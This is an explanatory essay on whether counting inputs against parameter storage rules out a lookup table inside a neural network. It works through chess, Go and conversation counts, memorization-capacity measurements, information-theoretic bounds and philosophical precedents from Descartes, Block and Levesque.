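# Does counting inputs against parameters rule out a lookup table inside a neural network?

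## What is the counting argument, and what is it meant to rule out?

The counting argument compares the number of different inputs a neural network could face with the number of separate answers it has room to store. In chess, Go and ordinary language, the possible inputs far outnumber the answers a network could store, and many writers conclude that a network that does well in these domains cannot be working from a memorized table. Researchers at Google DeepMind, for example, drew that inference in 2024 about a chess network that picks moves from its own outputs, with no search program around it.

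A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The input might be a chess position or a typed question, and the output a move or the next word of a reply. The adjustable numbers in these steps are the network's parameters. Training changes them gradually until the outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right. The parameters hold everything the network retains from training, so their number limits its storage capacity, the number of bits of arbitrary data it can hold. The network's input space is the set of all possible inputs, such as all legal chess positions.

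A lookup table stores input-output pairs, as a phone book does, and produces an output by finding the entry for the given input. The simplest kind, a verbatim table, has a separate entry for every input.

### A game that fits in a table

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to play from a lookup table. Each of the nine squares is blank, X or O, which makes 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements, but only 5,478 of them can arise in play (five Xs and no Os cannot, for example). Four bits are enough to identify one of nine squares, so a list of the best move for every position, kept in an agreed order, takes up less than three kilobytes. A machine could play perfectly by looking up its moves in that list, without doing anything we would call thinking about the game.

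A lookup table for chess is possible in principle. Chess has a finite number of positions, and each has a best move (or several equally good ones), so a complete table would give the right move in one step. The obstacle is the table's size. Estimates of the number of chess positions exceed 10^40, while neural networks have billions or trillions of parameters.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

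1. The input space contains far more inputs than the network could store separate answers for.
2. The network gives good answers on inputs that it never met in training.
3. So the network does not get its answers from a stored table.

Premise 1 rules out a complete table, wherever the table came from. It does not rule out a partial one, because a network could memorize the most common positions, play those well, and play badly everywhere else. Premise 2 is meant to rule out that case, since a table copied from the training examples has no entry for a position that was not among them.

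"Never met in training" is a weaker condition than "out-of-distribution", though. A middlegame position that no one has ever reached can still look much like thousands of positions in the training data. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not contain. Premise 2, as people usually state it, covers good play on new positions of a familiar kind, but not good play on unfamiliar kinds.

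The word "table" is also somewhat vague. Suppose a system stores a million positions with their best moves and, given a new position, copies the move from the most similar stored one. This system might count as a table because it has entries, but each entry covers many similar positions. The arithmetic in premise 1 doesn't apply to it, because that arithmetic assumes one entry per input.

### Two conclusions that often run together

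Readers of the argument tend to come away with one of two beliefs. One is that the network is not a verbatim table. The other is that the network must therefore be searching or reasoning. The second belief is much stronger, and it follows from the first only if verbatim tables and search are the only options. They are not. At least four explanations of good play are on offer, and tic-tac-toe is simple enough to show all of them:

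- A verbatim table holds an entry for each of the 5,478 positions.
- A compressed table holds a store of rules or features, each covering many inputs, and combines the ones that match to give an answer. A mild version treats rotations and reflections of the board as the same position, which brings 5,478 entries down to 765.
- A general procedure without look-ahead works out the answer by a fixed method that is the same for every input, the way a schoolchild adds long numbers by carrying, and never represents a future move.
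- Runtime search generates possible continuations and compares them while computing the answer. From the empty board there are 255,168 ways a game of tic-tac-toe can go, few enough for a computer to run through all of them.

Any of the four can produce faultless play, so a spectator who sees only the moves cannot tell which one is at work.

The table can be compressed much further than symmetry allows. In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, published a tic-tac-toe program that chose the first available move from a list of eight rules. The program completes its own line if it can. Otherwise it blocks the opponent's line, makes a fork (a double threat), or stops the opponent from making one, in that order. After that it takes the centre, a corner opposite the opponent's, any corner, or any side. These eight rules replace several thousand table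 entries, and a program that follows them never loses. Most of them are heuristics in the strict sense, rules that map visible features of the input to a usually good answer without examining consequences. The fourth is less clearly a heuristic. One way to stop a fork is to make a threat that the opponent has to answer, which works only if the forced answer does not itself create the fork. Checking for that takes a small amount of look-ahead, which means representing future moves or states and using them to choose the present output. Look-ahead is weaker than full search, and a system can have a little of it in one part and none elsewhere. The four explanations are therefore probably not mutually exclusive, and a large network may well contain several.

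Reversed tic-tac-toe, where whoever completes a line loses, can be played by a general procedure without look-ahead. The first player takes the centre, then answers every move by marking the square directly opposite. This player cannot lose. Any line through the centre contains a pair of opposite squares, which always get one mark of each kind, so nobody can complete it. Any other line the first player might complete is the mirror image of one the opponent has already completed, which would have ended the game. The same rule works on every board with an odd side length, in any number of dimensions, so the player can handle an unlimited number of positions by storing only this rule.

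This toy game proves little about chess, where nobody knows a similar exact rule. But it does show that ruling out a verbatim table doesn't establish that a network searches. Counting positions can't settle whether a large collection of rougher rules could do for chess what one exact rule does here, because that depends on chess and on networks.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea is much older than neural networks. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines built to look and act like people and proposed two tests for telling them apart from real people. The first was conversation, since a machine might cry out when touched in a particular place but could not arrange words to suit whatever anyone says to it. The second was range, since a machine might do some things better than any person but would fail at others. Its organs "need a particular arrangement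 for each particular action", and no machine could have enough organs for everything that happens in a life. People manage because they have reason, which Descartes called a universal instrument.

Descartes gave no numbers. He judged it "morally" impossible to overcome the shortage of organs. Wheeler (2008), in *God's Machines*, follows the scholar John Cottingham in taking this to mean impossible for all practical purposes, though other scholars read it differently. On that reading, Descartes was making an informed judgment about what anyone could build, and later science could prove him wrong. Wheeler also cautions against picturing the organs as a rigid lookup table. In Descartes' physiology, the flow of fluids through the nerves could reshape the brain, so that a body's past changed its later responses. Descartes had in mind a collection of special-purpose mechanisms, some of them able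 to adapt, with the lookup table as the limiting case.

Descartes already drew both conclusions, moving from "not enough organs" to "a universal instrument" in a single sentence. Wheeler considers a possibility that Descartes skipped: human reason may itself be a collection of specialized skills, with gaps, that works in a wide range of situations but not in every possible one. If so, a shortage of special-purpose organs would not force anyone to posit a general-purpose faculty. Much the same reply can be made to people who infer from the size of chess that a network playing it must search.

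Descartes argued that a machine would fail because its organs are limited, whereas the modern argument starts from a machine that succeeds and infers what must be inside it.

The lookup table gained prominence in 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy used it to object to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge machines by whether their typed conversation could pass for a person's. In the preface to *Automata Studies*, a volume they edited, they argued that someone could in principle design a machine with a stored response for every possible combination of stimulus and past history. The machine would meet Turing's criterion by looking up its responses, but hardly anyone would say it was thinking. They concluded that a definition of thinking must involve something about how the machine arrives at its responses. Their objection didn't depend on the table's size, because the machine only had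 to be possible in principle.

The philosopher Ned Block described the machine in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) and roughly estimated its size. Programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are sensible. When the human judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and types its next line. It repeats this process until the hour ends. Block said the machine has the intelligence of a toaster. He assumed 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words (a figure he called utterly arbitrary) and a hundred sentences to the hour, which gives 10^1500 conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. The size didn't affect his argument, because he was disputing a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a logically possible machine is enough to refute such a claim.

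Block also suggested that a machine that only had to converse as well as most people do might get by with a relatively small number of stored conversations plus a "bag of tricks" like the one in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for keywords in order of rank, so that "father" took precedence over "everybody", and fell back on stock remarks when nothing matched. It could therefore reply to any sentence, and the version Block described was about two hundred lines of code. A short program can thus cover an input space, in the sense of having some response to everything in it, but covering it well is much harder. Block thought that such tricks only postpone the explosion in the number of cases, though he left open that they might postpone it for long enough.

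His hybrid is neither a verbatim table nor a search through consequences, so ruling out the table does not establish that a network searches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* makes the point most directly. It grants that the laws of physics exclude a full table for human behaviour, and cites a calculation on which a table for just fifty conversational exchanges would need about 10^22278 nodes. (That is more than twenty thousand orders of magnitude above Block's figure because the assumptions differ, but neither table would fit in the universe.) Excluding the giant table does not exclude every other kind of mere simulation, so the entry finds a serious gap in concluding that anything which passes Turing's test in the actual world must be intelligent. The argument about networks has the same gap if it concludes that a network must be searching because it cannot hold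 the full table.

### Why it matters which explanation is right

Suppose a company builds a system only to answer questions, with no planning program attached, so that from the outside it resembles a very good reference book. If good answers to hard questions require search at runtime, then training the system to give them will have produced a search process in its parameters, whether or not anyone intended it. "Searchless" means that no search program is attached to a network, but the network may still search internally. Planning moves on an imagined chessboard is very different from planning actions in the world, but a person responsible for such a system would still want to know that it compares options by their consequences, and what standard it uses to rank them.

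If heuristics are enough to produce good answers, then good answers alone are no evidence of hidden planning. The concern is then a different kind of failure, in which a rule based on visible features recommends the usual move in a position that only looks ordinary. A deep enough search can find the opponent's refutation before making the move.

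## How many inputs are there, and how much can a network store?

A lookup table needs an entry for every input it must distinguish, so the size of a chess table depends on whether an input is the position on the board or the whole game up to that point. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated the number of possible positions and the number of possible games, which differ by more than seventy orders of magnitude.

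### Chess positions and chess games

Shannon's larger figure counts games of a typical length, forty moves by each side before one player resigns. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10^3 possibilities, and forty such pairs of moves give 10^120. Shannon wanted to show that no machine could play perfectly by working through every continuation, because at one continuation per microsecond, the first move would take over 10^90 years. *The longest possible chess game* gives the maximum length as 8,848.5 moves, so the number of all possible games is far higher than 10^120.

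The smaller figure is for Shannon's "dictionary", which lists the correct move for each possible position. He put the number of positions at 64!/(32!(8!)^2(2!)^6), or roughly 10^43, and dismissed the design as unfeasible. The formula counts the ways of placing all 32 pieces on 64 squares, treating identical pieces as interchangeable. It is a rough guide at best because, as *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP)* points out, it includes some illegal positions, such as those with pawns on the first rank, and omits legal ones that arise after captures and promotions.

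A chess table needs only the smaller count, the number of positions, provided that "position" covers everything that affects the next move. Shannon's definition therefore includes the placement of the pieces, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), the last move (which affects en passant captures) and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (because fifty without either make a draw). When two games reach the same position in this sense, the player faces the same choice in both, so they can share an entry. The exception is the draw by repetition, which depends on earlier positions. Shannon ignored it for simplicity. A table can mostly ignore it too, because a player who always takes the shortest win never returns to an earlier position.

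The best current estimate is about 4.8×10^44 legal chess positions. Tromp (2025) obtained it by sampling, as he describes in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*. He constructed a set of about 8.7×10^45 positions that contains every legal one, and numbered them so that a computer could generate any position from its number. He then drew two million numbers at random. With help from other chess programmers, he determined whether each position was legal, either by producing a game that leads to it or by proving that no game does. A little over 5% were legal, which gives an estimate of (4.82 ± 0.03)×10^44 at 95% confidence.

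The sampling worked because the starting set was small. If any square could hold any piece or none, there would be 13^64 arrangements, or about 2×10^71. Fewer than one in 10^26 of those would be legal, so two million samples would almost certainly have included no legal positions.

Over 99% of these legal positions contain at least one promoted piece, and such positions are rare in ordinary games. *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (2021) cites a result by Steinerberger that at most about 1.53×10^40 legal diagrams, which show only where the pieces stand, contain no promoted pieces. Adding whose turn it is and the castling and en passant rights multiplies that figure by a few hundred at most, which still leaves it below 1% of Tromp's total.

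### Go, where the history matters

Go players place black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid. Each point is empty, black or white, which allows 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.74×10^172. An arrangement is legal only if every connected group of stones has an empty point next to it, because players remove any group that has none.

*Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) counts the legal positions exactly. On a 2×2 board, for example, 57 of the 81 arrangements are legal. The other 24 are the 16 with every point filled and 8 in which a stone has opposing stones on both sides. The full board has too many arrangements to check one at a time, so Tromp and Farnebäck's program builds it up point by point and tracks only the edge of the part built so far: the colours there, which stones still lack an empty neighbour, and which of those connect. Partial boards with the same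 edge can be completed in the same ways, so the program handles them together. Even so, a board of height 19 has up to 363 billion kinds of edge.

They reached the answer in January 2016. It has 171 digits and is about 2.08×10^170, or 1.2% of all arrangements. Achim Flammenkamp had estimated 2.089×10^170 by simulation in a newsgroup discussion that began in 1992, which is within half a percent of the exact figure. This close match gives some reason to trust sampling for chess, where it is still the best method available.

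The difference between positions and games matters more in Go. Tromp and Farnebäck assume the "superko" rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, so the legal moves depend on the game's history. The 57 positions on the 2×2 board give rise to 386,356,909,593 different games. A table that never broke this rule would need to distinguish histories, so the number of positions is only a minimum for the number of entries.

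### Sentences and conversations

A sensible reply depends on what the speakers have already said, so the inputs to a lookup table for conversation must be conversation histories. Block estimated that there are 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations. He started from a figure he credits to the psychologist George Miller, of about 10^30 grammatical English sentences twenty words long, which is an average of about 32 options per word. He supposed that 10^15 of these sentences are meaningful and that a conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500. Using all 10^30 sentences would give 10^3000.

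Block also described a smaller version of the machine, which stores a tree of conversations with a single reply to each thing the judge might type. If the two sides take turns, only the judge's fifty sentences multiply the possibilities, and the total drops to about 10^750. This halves the exponent, but the table is still far too large to store.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) counts the inputs a judge could type in one turn. With 500 characters per turn and 95 characters to choose from, there are about 7.3×10^988 possible inputs, nearly all of them gibberish. He therefore restricts the judge to the 10,000 most common words, plus up to 40 characters of invented words (such as names) and up to ten punctuation marks, with no more than 85 words in total. He estimates that this leaves 3.3×10^367 inputs per turn, though he calls the estimate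 extremely crude.

McDermott gives a tree of about 10^17,500 nodes for fifty exchanges, where a node is a point that the conversation could reach. (This is a slip, because 10^367 to the fiftieth power is 10^18,350.) The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a still larger figure for fifty exchanges, 10^22,278.

These language figures are much less certain than the ones for chess and Go. Nobody has counted the meaningful sentences of English, and a different rule about punctuation can change the exponent by hundreds. The figures are good evidence that the number is huge but a poor estimate of its size. They all depend mainly on the length of the conversation, because every extra turn multiplies the total by the number of things the judge could say next.

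### How many bits fit in a parameter

A computer usually stores each parameter of a network in 16 or 32 bits, but training cannot use all of that space. Researchers measure the usable part by training networks on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a network that predicts it well must have stored it. With ordinary text, a network could predict a sentence well either because it has stored that sentence or because it has learned English.

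Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, generated sequences of 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. They picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. A model that has learned nothing can do no better than give every possible sequence the same probability, 2^-704. If training raises the probability p of a particular sequence, the number of bits stored about it is

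704 + log2(p).

A model has stored all 704 bits of the sequence if it assigns it probability 1, and none if it predicts it no better than chance. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over the whole training set, then repeated the experiment with larger and larger sets. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity.

Their models were transformers, the design behind most current language models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 random sequences. The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter had 16 bits of space and 3.83 when it had 32, so doubling the space increased the amount stored by only 9%. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since training may miss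 the parameter settings that would store the most.

Other measurements range from under 1 to about 4 bits per parameter. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2025) reports the best-known one, about 2 bits per parameter for models trained on invented biographies. The differences seem to come mostly from how long the models are trained, what the researchers count as stored, and which parameters they include.

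Longer training alone can double the number of bits a network stores per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) note that Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-sequence test on a model with 2.2 million parameters. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when the total was still rising slowly.

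Morris and colleagues count partial knowledge as stored, so any rise in a sequence's probability adds to the total. Basareh and colleagues required perfect recall. They trained small networks on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the smallest network that got every fact right. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, the result was 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got only about 0.785 bits per parameter from small transformers that had to memorize one random label for each short input. Their number may be lower partly because their method scores only the label, though their training setup also differs in other ways.

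The amount stored per parameter also depends on where the parameters are. Tan and colleagues mainly studied adapters, small sets of new parameters trained on top of a model whose own parameters stay fixed. These stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. With about 37,000 parameters each, adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored 50% more than adapters on the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

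Basareh and colleagues found that the number of facts a network can memorize grows exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token inside it. This doesn't show that a moderately wide network could hold a chess lookup table, because the finding leaves out the table of token representations, which grows with the number of facts and accounts for 99% of the parameters in the largest case. The network in that case memorized 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. Dividing by the 4,617 remaining parameters gives about 150 bits each, several times more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the token representations. Counting every parameter brings the figure back to about 2 bits each.

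According to Basareh and colleagues, Tokio Kajitsuka and Issei Sato proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2025) that a transformer can memorize N facts with only about √N parameters. But N arbitrary yes-or-no answers contain N bits, so each parameter would have to hold about √N bits. Storing a trillion answers this way would take a million parameters of a million bits each. The network needs fewer parameters only because each one is more precise, and parameters in real networks have a fixed and modest precision.

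These figures are for data without patterns, and networks can do better when there is one. Song and Ye trained transformers on division in modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of remainders) and used their capacity figure to estimate how large a network would have to be to memorize the training answers one by one. Slightly smaller networks got nearly all the answers right, including answers to problems outside the training set. Basareh and colleagues likewise found that structured facts, such as sibling relationships, which hold in both directions, fit into smaller networks than unrelated facts. So bits per parameter is the right measure for a verbatim table, but it does not limit how many inputs a network can handle correctly by other means.

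### Working out the gap

The Google DeepMind chess network has 270 million parameters. At 3.6 bits each, it can store about 10^9 bits.

A table of best moves needs about 5 bits per position, because 5 bits can pick out one of 32 moves and a typical position offers about 30. If the entries follow an agreed order, the table doesn't have to store the positions. The total for 4.8×10^44 positions is then about 2.4×10^45 bits, which is 2.5×10^36 times what the network can hold. The network has room for the best moves in about 200 million positions.

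A bigger network barely helps. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models with published parameters, the largest of which had 1.6 trillion. A network with one trillion parameters could store about 3.6×10^12 bits, enough for about 700 billion positions, and would still be too small by a factor of nearly 7×10^32. To hold the whole table at this rate, a network would need more parameters than there are legal chess positions.

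The disagreement about bits per parameter makes no practical difference, as the next table shows. It lists how many times more storage the full chess lookup table needs than each network has.

| Bits per parameter | 270 million parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.785 (Song and Ye) | 1×10^37 | 3×10^33 |
| 1.8 (half of 3.6) | 5×10^36 | 1×10^33 |
| 3.6 (Morris and colleagues) | 2×10^36 | 7×10^32 |
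| 7.2 (double 3.6) | 1×10^36 | 3×10^32 |
| 32 (every bit of a 32-bit number) | 3×10^35 | 8×10^31 |

The last row is an upper limit, since a 32-bit number cannot hold more than 32 bits however the network is trained. The shortfall changes by a factor of about 40 between the lowest measurement and that limit, which is trivial next to 10^32.

Storing less per position doesn't make the table fit either. The table could record only whether each position is won, drawn or lost, rather than the best move, and the machine could look up every position one move ahead and choose the best. That takes about 1.6 bits per position. Even at one bit per position, the trillion-parameter network would be too small by a factor of more than 10^32. For the table to fit, the estimate of legal positions would have to be too high by at least that factor, but its stated margin of error is under 1%.

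The gap is far wider for Go. Storing a move takes about 9 bits, so a table with one move for each position needs about 2×10^171 bits. That is about 5×10^158 times what a trillion parameters can store.

For language, the gap depends on how much of the conversation the table has to cover. If Block's figure of 10^15 meaningful sentences is right, picking one of them as a reply takes about 50 bits. A table that only has to answer a single opening sentence therefore needs 5×10^16 bits, about 14,000 times what a trillion parameters can store. Bigger networks could conceivably close that gap. But if the table also has to cover the judge's second sentence, the factor rises to about 10^19, and each further sentence multiplies it by 10^15.

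## What exactly does the counting prove?

The arithmetic so far compares networks with one design, the verbatim table. The more general counting bound limits how many different input-output functions a system can implement with a given amount of storage, whether the system looks up its answers, applies rules or searches.

### Deriving the bound

A function here assigns one output to each input. With N inputs and M possible outputs, there are M choices for each input, so there are M^N functions.

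A system with B bits of storage can be in 2^B different states, because each bit is either 0 or 1. Suppose that nothing else about the system can vary, including the program that reads the storage. Each state then produces one function, so the system can realize at most 2^B functions. (It may realize fewer, since two states can produce the same one.) M^N equals 2^(N log2 M), so the share of all functions that the system can realize is at most

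2^(B − N log2 M).

Suppose a function takes a 10-bit input and outputs yes or no. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs and therefore 2^1024 possible functions. A system with 100 bits of storage can realize at most 2^100 of them, which is less than one in 10^278. That fraction stays small until the storage can hold almost the whole table. Even with 1,014 bits, ten short of the full table, the system can realize at most one function in 1,024.

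A verbatim table can represent any function because its entries are independent of one another. It therefore needs the full N log2 M bits, which is why no existing network can contain one for chess.

But the bound applies to search programs too. A one-megabyte chess program contains about 8 million bits, so programs of that size can realize at most 2^8,000,000 functions. That is a tiny share of the possible ways to assign moves to positions, yet such programs can play very well. Every chess-playing system ever built falls far short of N log2 M bits, so we can't use the shortfall to determine which of them search.

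The condition that nothing else can vary matters because a designer could otherwise hide answers in the program. If a network's wiring can vary, for example, the wiring counts as storage. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) includes it in its version of the bound. Each connection takes some bits for its strength and about 2 log2(W) more to record which two units it joins, where W is the number of parameters. For a trillion parameters, that adds about 80 bits per connection, which is far too few to close the gap for chess.

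### Why the count must be in bits

People often state the argument by comparing the number of positions with the number of parameters. This shorthand works only because each parameter in a real network holds few bits. In principle, a single parameter with enough precision could store any finite table.

The number 0.172853 holds the three values 17, 28 and 53. The first two digits give 17. Multiplying by 100 and dropping the whole part leaves 0.2853, which gives 28, and doing the same again gives 53. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) does this in binary and then turns the procedure into a smooth formula with a single adjustable parameter. With suitable values of that parameter, the formula draws animal shapes or produces a recording of a voice saying "Hello world". The parameter must be very precise. To store a thousand data points at 8 bits each, it needs about 8,000 binary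 digits, or 2,400 decimal ones. Boué stresses that the formula stores the data without compressing it or learning anything, so it is useless for predicting further values.

Boué's formula uses a sine function, which ordinary networks lack, but Vardi and colleagues proved a related result for a standard kind of network. In a ReLU network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network can memorize the labels of any N points with only about √N parameters, provided that no two points are too close together. The construction has three stages:

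1. The network maps every point to a position on a line, keeping the positions well apart.
2. It divides the line into about √N stretches, with about √N points in each. Every stretch has two very long numbers among the network's parameters, one containing the positions of its points and the other their labels. The network selects the pair for the stretch where the input lies.
3. It reads the positions out of the first number one at a time. When one matches the input, it reads the corresponding label out of the second number and outputs it.

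This is a verbatim table written into a network by hand. Each long number has about √N bits, so the total is about N bits, as the counting bound requires. Vardi and colleagues also proved that this precision is necessary, and that a designer can trade parameters against precision. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a million labels fit into 1,000 parameters of 1,000 bits each, or 10,000 parameters of 100 bits each. Kajitsuka and Sato's theorem about transformers has the same explanation.

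For ReLU networks, extra precision eventually stops helping. Vardi and colleagues cite an earlier result that a ReLU network with W parameters can realize every yes-or-no labelling of at most about W^2 points, however precise the parameters are. For a trillion parameters that is about 10^24 points, about twenty orders of magnitude fewer than the number of legal chess positions. So a ReLU network of that size could not hold a verbatim chess table, even with unlimited precision.

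### Allowing for mistakes

Strong chess networks make mistakes, so it may seem unfair to demand storage for a perfect table. Suppose instead that a system only has to give the right answer on a share 1 − e of the inputs. For an arbitrary yes-or-no function, it still needs about N(1 − H(e)) bits, where

H(e) = −e log2(e) − (1 − e) log2(1 − e)

is the binary entropy of e.

Anyone who has the system and a list of its mistakes can reconstruct the function exactly by flipping the answers on the list. For an arbitrary yes/no function on N inputs, the system and the list must together contain N bits. A list that marks a fraction e of the inputs takes about N × H(e) bits, so the system must supply the rest. When e = 0.1, H(e) is about 0.469, so a system that is right on 90% of inputs still needs about 53% of the storage of a perfect table.

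| Share of answers right | Bits per input, 1 − H(e) | Bits for 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 941 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 544 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 193 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 30 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

A verbatim table can reach 90% by storing 80% of the answers and guessing the rest by coin toss, which takes 819 bits in the example with 1,024 inputs. Cleverer encodings can use fewer bits, but none that works for arbitrary functions can go much below 544. Encodings close to that limit exist. *The Value of Help Bits in Randomized and Average-Case Complexity* (2014) proves that about 2^(N(1 − H(e))) answer lists are enough for every possible list to differ from at least one of them in at most a fraction e of its answers.

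Circuit theory uses the same reasoning. *Almost-natural proofs* (2008) takes each function that a small circuit can compute, together with all the functions that nearly agree with it. There are too few small circuits for these sets to cover every function, so there are some functions that no small circuit even approximates.

Allowing mistakes does not make a verbatim table for chess fit in a network. Suppose someone marks each of the 4.8×10^44 legal positions yes or no by tossing a coin. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter network could beat guessing on these marks by only about 5 parts in 10^17. Storing which of 32 moves is right takes 5 bits per position, and still about 4 bits if the network may be wrong 10% of the time. Chess can require fewer bits than this because several moves are often equally good. But even if half of the 32 moves were acceptable in every position, and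 which half was arbitrary, the network would need one bit per position to pick an acceptable move, far more than it can store.

The formula is less useful when one answer is much more common than the other. If only one input in a million should get a yes, a system that always answers no is right 99.9999% of the time and needs no storage. Guo and Li (2026) deal with this case in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* by counting the two kinds of mistake separately. Their system has to recognize a set of random facts among a far larger number of plausible claims. If it accepts every fact and also a share f of the false claims, it needs log2(1/f) bits per fact. That is about 6.6 bits when it accepts 1% of false claims, and each halving of that share takes one more bit. Letting the system also forget a tenth of the facts only lowers the requirement to about 5.5 bits, so a looser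 standard reduces the storage needed for each arbitrary fact but doesn't come close to eliminating it.

### Typical functions and structured ones

All these results concern arbitrary functions. Nearly every function is patternless, like one whose outputs are chosen by coin toss, and the bound shows that small systems can compute almost none of them. It doesn't show whether a particular function is one of the few they can compute.

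The contrast is very sharp for systems that copy the answer of the nearest stored example, like the chess player in the first section, which copies the move from the most similar position. Anthony (2026), in *Counting and Covering in Nearest-Neighbour Representations of Boolean Functions*, studies how many examples such a system needs when the inputs are strings of n bits and the answers are yes or no. If the examples must be possible inputs, almost every function needs about half of all inputs, or more. If they can be any points in space, almost every function still needs more than 2^(n−1)/n^2 examples, which is about 10^26 for 101-bit inputs. Yet the function that answers yes when most of the 101 bits are 1 needs only two examples, the strings of all zeros and all ones, because any input with more ones than zeros is closer to the second string.

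The number of examples a lookup table needs also depends on which examples the system can store. The function that answers yes when at least two of nine bits are 1 needs only two examples if they can be points placed anywhere, but 13, by Anthony's formula, if they must be possible inputs. For longer strings, some functions of this family need exponentially many examples if they must be possible inputs, but still only two if the points can be placed freely.

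### Adding twenty numbers

Addition is an even clearer case of a structured function with a vast input space. *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) uses it to respond to John Searle's Chinese Room. In that 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese holds a written conversation in it by following a book of instructions. In Levesque's "Summation Room", a person who cannot add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum.

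There are (10^10)^20 = 10^200 possible lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and Levesque's Book A is a table with an entry for each. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, the section for the second, and so on through twenty levels, then copies out the sum printed there. At about 38 bits per sum, the book would need about 4×10^201 bits. A partial table with only 10^20 entries would hardly help, because a list chosen at random would have one chance in 10^180 of being in it.

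Book B is a pamphlet. It contains a 10×10 table with the sum of every two digits, and four short procedures that build on one another:

- The first looks up the sum of two digits.
- The second uses the first to add a digit to a three-digit number.
- The third uses the second to add up a column of twenty digits.
- The fourth works through the ten columns from right to left. If a column comes to 137, the person writes down 7 and carries 13 to the next column.

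Book B gives the right sum for all 10^200 lists, and it would take only a few lines in a modern programming language. Suppose it takes up 100,000 bits. Addition is one of the functions that books of that size can implement, although they can implement only about one in 2^(4×10^201) of the functions that assign a possible sum to each list.

For a machine that does these sums, the counting argument rules out Book A but does not show how the machine works. Levesque goes further and argues that, without a complete table, the only way to get the sums is to take the numbers apart, operate on the pieces and combine the results, and that any such procedure should be called addition. He accepts systems that get the same answers by combining a stored table with a procedure in very different proportions. Book D uses a 100×100 table to look up two digits at a time, and Book C uses a table of 10^20 entries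 to look up whole ten-digit numbers, while in binary a 2×2 table is enough.

Levesque's further conclusion is plausible, but it rests on what we know about addition rather than on the number of inputs. He extends it to conversation, arguing that if nobody can fake sums, nobody can fake fluent Chinese, which is more complex. That step is less secure because a conversation, unlike a sum, allows many acceptable replies, and a collection of rough rules might find one often enough.

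### Is chess patternless?

Counting shows that no network could store a typical function of this size, but this applies to chess only if chess is like a typical function. The standard way to measure this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a translator of fixed length can run programs from one language in another. For nearly all functions, the shortest program is about as long as the complete table, but for addition it is tiny.

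No general method can calculate a table's Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a program, say 100,000 bits long, could do this for any table. Then a program only slightly longer could go through all possible tables in order, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print that table. This contradiction means the calculating program cannot exist. Trying all short programs fails too, because some of them run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

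Upper limits on the Kolmogorov complexity are easy to find because, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, the length of any actual encoding is one. However, failing to find a short program is weak evidence that none exists. The digits of pi look random and pass many statistical tests, but a short program produces them all.

We already know a short program for perfect chess. It contains the rules and an instruction to try every continuation to the end of the game, then choose the move with the best guaranteed result. The program fits in a few thousand characters, or some tens of thousands of bits, while the table of best moves takes about 2.4×10^45 bits. Chess is therefore extremely compressible in Kolmogorov's sense, which means it is not patternless.

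That program is useless in practice because, by Shannon's estimate, it would take 10^90 years to choose its first move. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, whereas a network does a fixed and fairly small amount of arithmetic for each move. The relevant quantity is therefore the length of the shortest program that plays well and runs fast enough. With a time limit, we could in principle find that program by testing every program on every position, but there are far too many of both. Nobody has proved that a fast program for perfect chess must be large, or found a small one. A program that only has to play very well might be smaller.

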